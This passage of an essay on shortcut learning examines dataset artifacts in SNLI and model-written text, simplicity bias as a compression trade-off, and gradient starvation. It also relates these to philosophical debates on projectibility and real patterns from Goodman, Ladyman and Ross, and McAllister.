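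This is good evidence against the claim that models ignore the premise, but it does not rule out shortcuts. A model that applies the overlap rule also uses the premise, because it has to check which words the premise contains. A test for a particular cue has to change that cue without changing the right answer. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this for models that judge where an agent went wrong. It moves one cue within the record of an attempt and leaves the error in place.

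More recent language models do well on SNLI without the usual training on it, though they may have seen it in their general training data. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, gave six such models twelve examples each and found accuracies of 82% to 90% on a sample of 1,000 pairs. They also split each hypothesis into simple claims and asked the models about each claim separately. Even when a model labelled the whole hypothesis correctly, its answers about the separate claims were logically inconsistent with that label in 10% to 20% of cases. Give-away words could cause these inconsistencies, but so could awkwardly worded claims, such as "The thing being swept is up".

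### Sentences written by language models

Developers now often use language models in place of paid writers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, rebuilt about a quarter of SNLI by giving GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all now old models, nearly the same instructions as SNLI's writers. They checked 300 pairs from each dataset by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's, so GPT-4's sentences were at least as accurate as the writers'.

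The language models' hypotheses were also much easier to label without the premise. Proebsting and Poliak trained two hypothesis-only classifiers on SNLI, a simple word-counting one and a version of BERT. They scored 64% and 72% on SNLI's own test examples, but 82% and 88% on GPT-4's. Classifiers don't usually do better on data from a new source than on data like their training set. These probably did because GPT-4's hypotheses contain many of the same patterns as the crowd workers', and contain them more consistently. BERT classifiers trained on a language model's sentences scored between 86% and 96% on new sentences from the same model.

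GPT-4 used the word "swimming" in roughly one in three of the contradictions it wrote. The word occurs 16,281 times in its training hypotheses, 92% of them in contradictions, and the phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times. Mistral more often wrote "sitting on a bench". The example of a true caption in the instructions began with "There", and that word became a strong sign of entailment in the sentences GPT-4 and Mistral wrote.

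Some of this repetition may come from the set-up. Each model saw one caption at a time, with no record of having already used "swimming" thousands of times, whereas the human workers had a help page with an instruction not to reuse sentences. The models may also have learned SNLI's style from SNLI itself. Their sentences shared few words with the workers' sentences for the same captions, so they did not simply copy them, but they could still have imitated the style.

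In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent such clues in a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures. Labelling one pair correctly requires knowing that a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall is a kind of durian, not bedding. GPT-5.2 wrote the sentences under rules that banned, among other things, simple negations and large differences in length. The researchers kept an example only if two filtering models both mislabelled it, and 2% passed in the first round. People from the eight countries covered then checked the results.

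Given only the hypotheses, two language models got F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 21% to 29%. Chomphooyod and colleagues point out that random guessing would score 33.3% and conclude that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. The scores are weak support for this. "Neutral" is a sensible answer without a premise, and a model that always gave it would have an average F1 of only 17% if the three labels were equally common. The two models also apparently had no training on SEA-NLI's hypotheses, so, unlike the SNLI classifiers, they had no chance to learn clues peculiar to the dataset they were tested on.

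Simpler rules did better. One ignored the premise and labelled the longest hypotheses "entailment", the middle ones "contradiction" and the shortest "neutral". It reached an F1 of 54% on the harder part of SEA-NLI, which Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute partly to the large share of entailments there. On the rest, where the labels are more balanced, the length rule reached only 39%, but ranking the hypotheses by word overlap with the premise reached 54%.

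### How people write contradictions

The word "nobody" predicts contradiction in SNLI because many of the people who wrote its false captions chose sentences that would be false of almost any photo. Poliak and colleagues note that nothing in the task encouraged less obvious answers, and that psychologists who ask people for words or descriptions also get many repeated responses.

The habit extends beyond photo captions. MultiNLI's premises come from sources such as fiction, letters and telephone conversations, but a hypothesis-only classifier beats always guessing the most common label by nearly 20 percentage points. On SNLI the margin is more than 30 points, so some of the clues there probably depended on the captions. GPT-4's sentences suggest that the habit can also carry over to a machine trained on human writing.

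These regularities are part of the target domain for a psychologist studying how people contradict a statement on request, and for anyone predicting what the next 2,500 workers will write. But SNLI was meant to test whether a model can tell what follows from a sentence, including sentences that nobody wrote for a dataset. Two witnesses to a car accident may contradict each other without trying to. If one says that nobody was in the back seat, a lawyer still has to read the other's statement to find out whether they disagree.

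## Simplicity bias and the preference for shortcuts

A network trained on SNLI could learn that "nobody" predicts contradiction, or it could learn to compare the two sentences. Comparing them would get more labels right, but the rule about "nobody" is much shorter. Simplicity bias is a preference for functions with short descriptions, and it is a common explanation of why networks learn shortcuts. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) use description length to work out when a learner should prefer a short rule to a more accurate one.

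### Length against accuracy

The description length of N labels is the length of a model p, written L(p), plus the cost of encoding the labels with it. Even the best possible predictor may need some bits per label, because the input may not settle the answer. Call that number H, and call the excess bits per label from using p instead D(p). The expected total is

L(p) + N × (H + D(p)).

N × H is the same for every model, so an ideal compressor picks the model with the smallest value of

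L(p) + N × D(p).

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to state and has 0.40 excess bits per label, while the intended rule takes 10,100 bits and has an excess of 0.05. (If the input always settles the label, these figures correspond to rules that are right about 92% and 99.4% of the time.) With 10,000 examples, the shortcut costs 4,100 bits and the intended rule 10,600. With 100,000 examples, the shortcut costs 40,100 bits and the intended rule 15,100. They cost the same when the bits saved on the labels equal the extra length of the intended rule:

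N = (10,100 − 100) / (0.40 − 0.05) ≈ 28,600.

Below that number of examples, the shortcut is the better compression of the dataset, even though it makes more mistakes.

The crossover depends on how much worse the shortcut predicts the collected labels than the intended rule does. If the shortcut's excess were 0.051 bits per example instead of 0.40, the intended rule would need ten million examples to overtake it. If both had an excess of 0.05, the shortcut's total description would be 10,000 bits shorter for any number of examples, so an ideal compressor would never switch, however much data was collected in the same way. The file-size cue in the children's X-rays comes close to this case, since it was right about 99% of the time in the training pool.

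Making the data more varied can help when adding more of the same kind cannot. If replacing some examples with ones from places where the shortcut fails raised the shortcut's excess from 0.40 to 0.75 bits, the crossover would fall to about 14,300 examples.

### Large datasets and environment cues

More data can also make an ideal compressor abandon the intended rule. In Marty and colleagues' second case, the data come from several environments, such as different hospitals, and the input contains clues to which environment it came from. A model that uses everything available predicts with

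p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, e) p(e | x),

where the sum runs over the environments e. In other words, it works out which hospital an X-ray probably came from and then applies whatever goes with illness at that hospital. This is the best possible predictor for the hospitals in the dataset, but it may fail at a new one.

Suppose such a model takes 60,100 bits to state and has an excess of 0.01 bits per label. It costs less than the intended rule once

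N > (60,100 − 10,100) / (0.05 − 0.01) = 1,250,000.

The intended rule is therefore favored only when there are between about 28,600 and 1,250,000 training examples. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the amount of training data can sometimes keep a model from learning unreliable cues.

There may be no such window. If the environment model took only 11,000 bits, it would overtake the shortcut at about 27,900 examples, and the intended rule would never need the fewest bits. This could easily happen with medical images. In Zech and colleagues' X-rays, most small regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital, so a network could probably learn to recognise it from few examples.

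The claim that compression favours shortcuts is therefore true only under certain conditions. For an ideal compressor choosing between one shortcut and the intended rule, they are:

| | Shortcut predicts the collected labels worse | Both predict them equally well | Shortcut predicts them better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shortcut is shorter** | Shortcut wins on small datasets | Shortcut always wins | Shortcut always wins |
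| **Shortcut is longer** | Intended rule always wins | Intended rule always wins | Shortcut wins on large datasets |

### Measuring the length of a model

To test this account on real networks, one needs a figure for L(p). Counting parameters would give a huge number that hardly depends on what the network has learned. Marty and colleagues instead use prequential coding, the method by which Blier and Ollivier sent the MNIST labels without sending the network's parameters. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces it to work by Dawid (1984) and Rissanen (1978). If sender and receiver retrain the network before every label, the total is

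Σ −log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where pᵢ is the model trained on the first i − 1 examples. The receiver ends up with both the labels and the final model, p_N. Subtracting what the labels would have cost under p_N leaves an estimate of the length of the model alone:

L(p_N) ≈ Σ [log₂ p_N(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ)].

For example, suppose a network needs 1 bit per label for the first 1,000 labels, 0.5 for the next 1,000 and 0.1 from then on. It uses 0.9 bits more than its final rate for each of the first 1,000 labels and 0.4 more for each of the next 1,000, so the estimated length of the model it learns is 1,300 bits. By this measure, a model is simple if the network can learn it from few examples.

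*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes the subtraction as useful for crude estimates but not rigorous. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) has since made it more rigorous by proving that the excess is an upper bound on a description length of the trained parameters. That length depends on which parameters the training algorithm tends to produce, so it may differ a lot from the length of a program a person would write for the same rule.

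### Coloured and watermarked digits

Marty and colleagues tested their predictions on an adapted version of an existing benchmark of coloured handwritten digits. The task was to classify each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). Each picture came from one of two environments. In one, low digits were green and high digits were red, and in the other the colours were reversed.

In the first experiment, shape always determined the label, and three quarters of the pictures came from the same environment, so a rule based on colour was right 75% of the time. Networks trained on few pictures relied mainly on colour, and those trained on more relied on shape.

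The second experiment made the environment hard to recognise. The two environments were equally common, so colour alone did not predict the label, and the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape predicted the label only 85% of the time. They also replaced the last column of pixels in each picture with a watermark, one of 50 random patterns for its environment. The watermark identifies the environment, which together with the colour determines the label exactly, even when it has been flipped. To use this cue, a network has to memorise 100 patterns. Networks relied most on shape when trained on datasets of intermediate size, and those trained on the largest datasets used the watermark instead.

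To predict the dataset size at which each switch would happen, Marty and colleagues trained separate networks on data in which they had shuffled every feature except one. They estimated the length of each model from its learning curve, and the code length per label from its loss on the original data. To find the actual switches, they trained networks on the full data, then shuffled one feature at a time across the test pictures to see which shuffle reduced performance most. They repeated this with different amounts of noise and different numbers of watermarks. The predicted and observed dataset sizes were close in value, with a correlation of 0.976.

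This is strong evidence that the trade-off governs these networks, but weaker evidence about compression in general. The predicted and observed switches both come from the same kind of network, so the experiment mainly shows that how fast a network learns each cue separately predicts which one it will use when it has both. That result is still substantial, because the separate learning curves could have failed to predict the switches.

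Marty and colleagues also point out several limits. Their theory predicts sudden switches because each candidate model uses a separate set of features, but the real networks switched gradually and probably mixed cues near the crossover. Real tasks have many partly predictive features that interact. The networks had only two hidden layers, because estimating lengths this way requires training a network from scratch for every point on the curve.

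### Simple features and easy features

Earlier experiments had found that networks can ignore everything except the simplest cue. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defined simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. Its artificial examples had 50 coordinates. On one, a single cut separated the two classes. On each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cuts. Any one coordinate was enough to determine the label, but the networks used only the simple one. Randomising the other 49 did not affect performance, while randomising the simple one reduced it to chance.

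The same thing happened with pictures made by stacking a handwritten 0 above a photo of a car or a handwritten 1 above a photo of a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when trained on the vehicle photos alone.

An ideal compressor would also ignore the complex features completely, although Shah and colleagues present this behavior as surprising. Once one rule predicts every label, adding a second makes the model longer without reducing the number of bits needed to encode the labels.

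They then made the simple coordinate uninformative for 10% of examples, so that it predicted the label correctly 95% of the time, while each complex coordinate (now with seven bands) still predicted it perfectly. The networks still used only the simple coordinate and scored 94% to 95% on new examples. When the researchers removed the simple coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100%.

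Even an ideal compressor might have missed the perfect rule here. The complex rule saves a full bit per label when the simple coordinate is absent, but only about 0.1 bits per label when it is present, because it then helps only on the roughly one in ten examples where the simple coordinate is uninformative. An ideal compressor could therefore need about ten times as many examples to switch to the complex rule as it needs to learn that rule on its own. The training scores are better evidence that the networks were not ideal compressors. The networks fitted between 98% and nearly 100% of the training labels, so they must have memorised many of the exceptions, and memorising random exceptions does not save bits.

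Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, varied the accuracy and difficulty of features separately. Their inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros. An easy feature, which a single layer could extract, depended on the first half of the string. A hard feature, based on exclusive-or, depended on the second half and matched the label 90% of the time. After training on 256 examples, the network relied more on the easy feature than the hard one even when the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time.

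An easy feature that is right 80% of the time leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty per label, and a hard feature that is right 90% of the time leaves 0.47, so the hard feature saves about 65 more bits over 256 labels. An ideal compressor would use the easy feature only if its rule were more than 65 bits shorter. The difference might be smaller than that in an ordinary programming language, where the hard feature's exclusive-or is a basic operation written in a few symbols. Exclusive-or takes many more bits to encode for a network that has to learn it from examples. Whether compression explains the preference for the easy feature therefore depends on the code used to measure the length of the rules.

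Hermann and Lampinen also found that the features a network relies on after training are related to those easiest to extract from it before training. When two features of a picture both predicted the label perfectly, networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. Simple classifiers applied to the upper layers of untrained networks were also most accurate for colour and least accurate for texture.

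Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, use the term "availability" for this ease of extraction. In one test, a core feature matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature 85%, but the researchers scaled up the shortcut's values by a factor of 64 relative to the core's. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the statistically best classifier would. Deeper networks showed a stronger bias, and networks without nonlinear units showed almost none. In images, networks also relied more on an object when it was made larger, which may help explain why they rely on backgrounds.

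Multiplying a feature by 64 adds no information about the label, and a short program can undo it. But it changes how quickly gradient training picks up the feature, so it would also change a description length estimated from learning curves. These networks favor features that are easy for them to learn, and a short description in some general language is only one possible reason a feature is easy. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut also becomes more available as its correlation with the label increases, so availability and accuracy are not entirely separate.

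Most of this evidence comes from datasets built to study simplicity bias. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers used these datasets because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature. It's much harder to say what the simplest feature is in an ordinary photograph.

### Gradient starvation

Once a network has learned one cue, training can stop it from learning a second. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation, and *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) analysed it for the usual classification loss.

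If a network gives the correct label for a training example a probability of p, the gradient of the loss with respect to its output is proportional to 1 − p. At first p is about 0.5. Once the network has learned a shortcut that raises p to 0.99, the gradient is 50 times smaller. The example may contain other useful features, but it now contributes very little to learning them.

Pezeshki and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified network with two classes and two coupled features. If s₁ is the strength of the stronger feature and z₂ is how much the trained network responds to the weaker one, then

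dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0,

so strengthening one feature reduces what the network finally learns about the other.

Their remedy replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. This keeps the network from becoming very confident, so the gradient does not fade as much. They tested it on pictures of coloured digits. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training pictures, while shape could match it in at most 75% because a quarter of the labels were wrong. In the test pictures, colour matched the label only 10% of the time. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training, 68.4% with the output penalty, and 73.0% for networks trained on grey pictures.

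Colour was both simpler and more accurate in that training set, so an ideal compressor would have used it regardless of the number of pictures. The penalty helped only by making the network fit the training labels less well, which lowered training accuracy from 91.1% to 70.0%. The network still learned colour, but it also learned shape and was less confident in colour when the two disagreed. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the strength of the penalty using the test pictures, so someone who did not know how the colours would change could not expect to reach 68.4%.

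A variant of the penalty also helped a network tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures. Accuracy on the group that the network classified worst rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

Pezeshki and colleagues also discuss a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can get every move right by following the arrows. They see the problem as the network then ceasing to learn chess, and write that "learning the red arrows is not an issue per se". But stopping is correct for an ideal compressor, because knowing chess would not shorten the description of a book that already has the arrows. A model that can play without arrows therefore needs training that rewards learning chess even though the book makes it redundant.

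### Why the same bias usually helps

Without some preference for simple functions, networks would hardly generalise at all. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied functions with seven yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. After training on 64 of the combinations, 2⁶⁴ functions still fit the training data, and a learner that picked one at random would be right on half of the remaining combinations on average.

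Mingard and colleagues set the parameters of networks at random, without training them, and recorded which function each network computed. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how short a general-purpose compression method could make the list of its outputs. The probability of getting a particular function fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ, so the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. The fall in probability with K also suggests that the functions that are simple for a network are roughly those that are simple for an ordinary compressor, though availability can produce exceptions.

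Drawing a network's starting weights from a wider range weakened its simplicity bias. Networks trained this way did much worse on simple target functions and on the standard image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. On very complex target functions, networks with either level of bias did badly. So the bias helps when the function that produced the labels is simple, as many useful functions seem to be.

In these experiments, the training and test examples came from the same source. A standard result in learning theory, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, use in their argument, shows why that matters. If the shortest rule that fits all n training examples takes k bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

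(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For a 100-bit rule that fits 10,000 examples, the bound on the error rate is 0.74% at 99% confidence. It holds whether the rule is a shortcut or the intended one, but it does not apply to examples from another source.

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with strings of zeros followed by the same number of ones. Among strings of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify, so a learner can classify all of them correctly by listing those two. That list may be shorter than a counting rule, but it wrongly rejects 000111. Adding longer strings to the training data would help more than repeating the short ones, which would not help at all, because the list grows with each new matching string while the counting rule stays the same size.

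Another option is to hide the cue, since a network cannot use a cue it cannot see, however short the rule would be. Yang and colleagues trained networks to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. One read the whole written-out calculation, and the other read only the current subproblem. On new calculations no longer than those in training, both were right at least 99.6% of the time. On calculations one and a half to two times the training limit, the network that read everything was right 14.2% of the time, while the other was right 99.6% of the time. Shortcuts may explain only part of that gap, since very long inputs can cause other problems.

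*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that have long gone unsolved, and uses a small network to find such solutions. If the small network does well on a hard task, the dataset probably contains a shortcut. This is sensible for cues like file size, but some problems that look hard have simple answers, and some shortcuts are complex. For example, a network too small to memorise a hundred watermarks would not have revealed the watermarks in Marty and colleagues' digits.

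## Projectibility: patterns that carry over to new cases

Suppose people have examined a thousand emeralds and every one was green. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1954 that these observations fit the prediction that the next emerald will be blue just as well as they fit the seemingly safe prediction that it will be green. He made up the word "grue" to show this. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* uses a version in which an object is grue if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. All thousand emeralds are grue, and if all emeralds are grue, the next one will be blue.

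Goodman called a word projectible if its observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones. He counted "green" as projectible and "grue" as not, but the term names this difference without explaining it. Either word can be used to predict all thousand reports without error, so neither leaves exceptions to encode.

Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the language. In ours, "grue" has a longer definition, which mentions a time. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) explains why Goodman was not satisfied with this as a reason to prefer "green". Let "bleen" mean blue before that time and green after it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue before that time and bleen after it, so in their language "green" has the longer definition. Switching from one programming language to another changes the length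 of the shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the data, but that number can easily be larger than the few bits separating "green" from "grue".

Shortcuts cause the same trouble with ordinary words. If every sick child's X-ray so far shows a shadow on the lungs and is also a large file, then each new one confirms two generalisations, that sick children's X-rays show shadows and that they are large files. These make different predictions only when an X-ray has one feature without the other. File sizes do change when another hospital saves the pictures, whereas nobody really expects emeralds to turn out blue.

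Goodman's own answer was that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have relied on it in many past predictions, whereas they have never relied on "grue". He had reservations about this answer because our vocabulary may be a historical accident, and *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) argues that it fails to solve the riddle. Entrenchment helps even less with shortcuts, because a pattern can fail to carry over even when its terms are entrenched. "Not" and "contradiction" are both entrenched, but the link between the word "not" and the label "contradiction" doesn't carry over to new cases.

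W. V. Quine tried to explain why some predicates strike us as natural. In a passage quoted in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he calls the sense of similarity one of "man's animal endowments" and presumes that natural selection produced it, insofar as it fits the regularities of nature. Our ancestors did better by grouping green things together than they would have by grouping grue things. Science later replaces this inborn sense with better standards of similarity.

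Quine's argument gives people some reason to trust the groupings that come easily to them, and it may help explain why a person looks at the horse and ignores the copyright tag. But our ancestors never had to read X-rays, so their survival is weak evidence about which features of an X-ray will carry over to another hospital. As Buckner points out, the argument also doesn't show that predicates we find unnatural fail to project, so a network may find a reliable cue that no human would notice.

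### Ladyman and Ross's definition

James Ladyman and Don Ross, in their book *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), made projectibility part of what it means for a pattern to be real. Their definition adds two requirements about description length. A pattern P is real if and only if:

1. P is projectible.
2. P has a model that carries information about some data D, in an encoding cheaper than the bit map of D.
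3. No physically possible device can compute D from another real pattern that is cheaper than P.

As Suñé and Martínez explain in *Real patterns and indispensability*, one thing projects another if a computer can calculate the second from the first. For example, the present positions and velocities of some planets project their later positions, given the equations of motion. A pattern is projectible if it makes this possible for many unobserved inputs. Ladyman and Ross require many inputs because otherwise a program that merely stores one input with its output would qualify. Suñé and Martínez reply that one could join all the inputs into one long input and all the outputs into one long output, then store that pair. They prefer to require that a very short program can do the calculation.

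The second condition is close to Dennett's criterion. It is stated in terms of a model because we sometimes have no direct access to the pattern, as with the interior of the Sun. Ladyman and Ross measure efficiency by logical depth, the number of steps a computer takes to produce something from its shortest program. Suñé and Martínez instead use the length of that program, which is the more common measure.

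The third condition prevents redundancy. If two patterns convey the same information about the data, we should count only the one that takes less computation. Ladyman and Ross want a list of exactly the patterns someone would need to reconstruct the data in full.

### A padded pattern and a repair

Suñé and Martínez found that the third condition doesn't exclude redundant patterns. The Kolmogorov complexity of D, written K(D), is the length of the shortest program that outputs D. K(D|P) is that length when the program can use P as an input. P carries information about D if K(D|P) is smaller than K(D).

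Their example starts with three random strings, A₁, A₂ and A₃, of 200 megabytes each. Joined together they make A, and two copies of A make the dataset D. D is 1,200 megabytes long, but K(D) is about 600, because a program can store A once and print it twice. Another string, Q, consists of A₁ and 200 megabytes of unrelated random digits.

| String | Its own complexity (MB) | Complexity of D given the string (MB) |
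|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | almost 0 |
| A₁ | 200 | 400 |
| Q | 400 | 400 |

Q is A₁ with useless padding, so it should fail. But the third condition excludes Q only if something shorter than Q can produce all of D, and nothing under 600 megabytes can. For the same reason, the condition doesn't exclude any other string that carries some information about D and is shorter than K(D).

Throwing out the longer of any two informative strings would be too crude, because the longer one might describe a different part of the data. Suñé and Martínez instead call Q dispensable for D if there is another pattern P such that

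K(D|P, Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q).

In other words, P is simpler than Q, and once you have P, adding Q does not shorten the description of D any further. A₁ makes Q dispensable. A does not make A₁ dispensable, since A is longer, and A₁ does not make A dispensable, since A still saves 400 megabytes once you have A₁. On their definition, a pattern is real if it carries information about at least one dataset and is not dispensable for that dataset.

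### Which new cases count?

These definitions are surprisingly favorable to shortcuts. Suppose that, in a dataset of X-rays, either of two rules is enough to determine every label from the images. One rule uses file size and takes 100 bits to state, and the other uses the lungs and takes 10,100 bits. Adding the lung rule to the file-size rule saves no bits, and the lung rule is longer, so it is the one we can drop for this dataset.

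The lung rule can still count as real, because the definition requires only one dataset for which the rule is needed, such as X-rays from a hospital where file size is unrelated to illness. But the file-size rule also counts as real by this definition, because it is needed for the first dataset.

Suñé and Martínez anticipate a problem of this kind. Anyone can make a random string "real" by writing it down twice and calling the result a dataset. They therefore restrict the definition to bona fide datasets, which come from the world through actual empirical research, and leave others to work out what that means. Excluding invented datasets isn't enough to exclude shortcuts. The children's X-rays came from a real hospital, and real workers wrote the sentences in SNLI. The definition would exclude the file-size rule only if a bona fide dataset had to represent the target domain, but that would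 leave the hard part of the problem to the term "bona fide".

Ladyman and Ross's separate condition for projectibility looks more promising, but it does not specify which unobserved cases a pattern must project to. Vangala and colleagues' file-only classifier was nearly always right on held-out parts of the training pool but did no better than chance on the official test set. Both sets were unobserved cases, so the classifier's rule projects to some unobserved cases and not others. Ladyman and Ross also require that a pattern be projectible from a perspective that someone could physically occupy. This doesn't exclude the rule either, because a person sorting the rest of the training pool occupies such a perspective.

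It is therefore better to describe a pattern as projectible to a particular set of new cases than as projectible in general. The file-size rule carries over to more X-rays collected in the same way. A doctor who wants to use it next year needs it to carry over to next year's patients, and as far as anyone knows, it doesn't.

### McAllister's case that every pattern is real

Dennett, Ladyman and Ross assume that some patterns in data correspond to structures in the world and others do not. McAllister argues that nobody can make this distinction, and that if any pattern is real, all of them are. He rejects any criterion that assumes we already know which structures exist or that depends on anyone's interests.

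He starts from the fact that one can write any dataset as the sum of any pattern and a remainder. For example, measurements of sea height contain a flattened sphere, which oceanographers attribute to the Earth's rotation. They also contain large hills and valleys due to uneven gravity, which make the sea about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, and much smaller differences, such as about 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal, which tides, currents and winds help to explain. Someone who picks out one of these patterns treats the rest as noise.

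The same arithmetic works for labels. If 1 stands for "sick", 0 stands for "healthy", and 1 + 1 equals 0, then adding a list of errors to the pattern "sick whenever the X-ray has the mark of Mount Sinai Hospital" gives the labels exactly. In SNLI, "not" can stand for contradiction with one list of exceptions, or for entailment with another. Even a series of coin flips could serve as the pattern. McAllister is right that all these decompositions exist, but some take more bits to state than others. For 1,000 yes-or-no labels, the coin flips take 1,000 bits to state and don't reduce the bits needed for the labels, so Dennett's criterion can still reject them.

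McAllister doubts that we can tell whether a pattern reflects a structure in the world by how well it compresses the data. A dataset may contain one pattern caused by such a structure and another that nothing caused. He argues that an experimenter could make the uncaused pattern compress the data better than the caused one by changing the other causes at work, without changing the structure.

Zech and colleagues' cohorts, which differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between two hospitals, come close to this experiment. An ideal code that ignores the images uses about 5,730 bits for the 20,000 labels in each cohort. When both hospitals have a rate of 5%, knowing the hospital does not shorten the code. When the rates are 9.9% and 0.1%, it shortens the code to about 4,770 bits, although pneumonia affects the lungs in the same way in both cohorts. Similarly, if SNLI's instructions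 had forbidden workers to write contradictions by adding "not", the word would have saved fewer bits, though its meaning would be the same.

So the saving does depend on the other causes. But this makes trouble for the second half of the argument, because the hospital mark compressed the labels only after the researchers had arranged for it to do so. An experimenter who makes a pattern fit the data has given it a cause. Compression hasn't then picked out something uncaused. (Dennett also asks only for a description shorter than the bit map, so a second pattern can save more bits without making the first unreal.)

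McAllister's objection to projectibility is that a pattern never disappears from new data. Any dataset contains any pattern with some amount of noise, so a failed prediction is only a reason to revise our estimate of the noise. To call the pattern unreal, we would have to set a limit on the noise, and any such limit is arbitrary.

This seems fair for describing two complete datasets, but when the first is used to predict the second, it leaves out the extra bits needed when the prediction is wrong. A code fitted to the cohort with rates of 9.9% and 0.1% would need about 8,090 bits for the labels of the balanced cohort, about 2,360 more than a code that ignored the hospital. For "not", suppose that 60% of sentences with the word are contradictions in one dataset, with the rest split evenly between the other two labels, and that all three labels are equally common among such sentences in another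 dataset. A code fitted to the first dataset saves about 0.21 bits per label there and loses about 0.21 in the second.

A limit on noise need not be arbitrary. A pattern learned from old data can reduce or increase the number of bits needed to encode new data, and the limit can be set at zero, where it does neither. Which side of zero a pattern falls on still depends on the new data used, so projectibility is not an absolute test.

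McAllister has another argument against giving weight to prediction. In a dataset containing every observation that science will ever make, the order in which people made the observations would not help us identify which patterns are real. This is true, but if the dataset records where each X-ray came from, we can also see that the hospital mark goes with pneumonia in some collections and not in others, without knowing which collection came first.

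### Does everything in the data have a cause?

McAllister argues that the world causes all the variation in a dataset, so some part of the world must cause each component of that variation. If a component had no cause, he says, the total variation would be undetermined.

This doesn't follow. If a ward has seven patients, we can write seven as twelve minus five, but twelve patients need not have arrived and five need not have left. The causes determine the total without determining each number in every sum that equals it. We know that the Earth's rotation explains one component of the height of the sea because we have a theory of rotating bodies, not because we can subtract a flattened sphere from the measurements.

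A match between two things can also be a coincidence, even if each has a cause. Every reading from the dead salmon in the MRI scanner had a cause, and so did the timing of the task the salmon was supposedly performing, but the readings matched the timing by chance.

The hospital mark and the word "not", by contrast, save far too many bits for luck to be a good explanation. Pooling two hospitals' X-rays made the mark a cue, and the workers' writing habits made "not" one. Artifacts like these are evidence of their causes, so McAllister's conclusion is right about them even though his general argument fails.

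He gives an example from astronomy. Ozone in the atmosphere absorbs some of the light from stars, which leaves lines in the spectra that astronomers record. Astronomers had treated these lines as noise, but Griffin (2005) used the lines in old records to work out how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century. Likewise, someone studying how hospitals use portable scanners might find the marks on Zech and colleagues' X-rays useful.

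But Griffin could use the lines because she knew they came from the Earth's atmosphere. Someone who thought they came from the stars would have drawn absurd conclusions from them. Someone using X-rays likewise needs to know what caused the link between the mark and pneumonia, not just that something did. If the cause is in the lungs, the link should hold for patients anywhere, but if it is in the way two hospitals' files were combined, the link will hold only for files combined in that way.

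This question can't be answered under McAllister's rule against assuming any knowledge of the world's structure. The rule may be reasonable for a metaphysician who wants to know what exists before science has established it, but hospital staff have no reason to follow it, since they can ask the technicians. Still, his conclusion agrees with Bareinboim and colleagues' proof about selection, which shows that two different populations can yield identical data.

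He also suspects that the world has as many structures as data has patterns, though he leaves this open. The X-rays are evidence against this, because several patterns had one common cause. Tokens, image processing and file compression can all reveal the hospital, so pooling hospitals with different pneumonia rates made each of them a cue for pneumonia. Someone who knows about this cause can deal with all the cues by balancing the rates, as Zech and colleagues did, without having to find each one.

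### What Ladyman and Ross could reply

Dennett planned to write a short response to each chapter of the 2026 volume that contains McAllister's argument, but he died before he could, according to the University of Arizona interview. Ladyman's chapter doesn't discuss McAllister, but it contains material that could be used to answer him.

Some of McAllister's objections concern the wording of the 2007 definition. He complains that the phrase "physically possible device" depends on current physics being true, and that the ban on redundancy allows at most one real pattern in each dataset. Neither complaint applies to Suñé and Martínez's version, which doesn't mention devices and keeps every pattern that adds information. Under their version, the flattened sphere and the hills and valleys in the sea would both count as real patterns.

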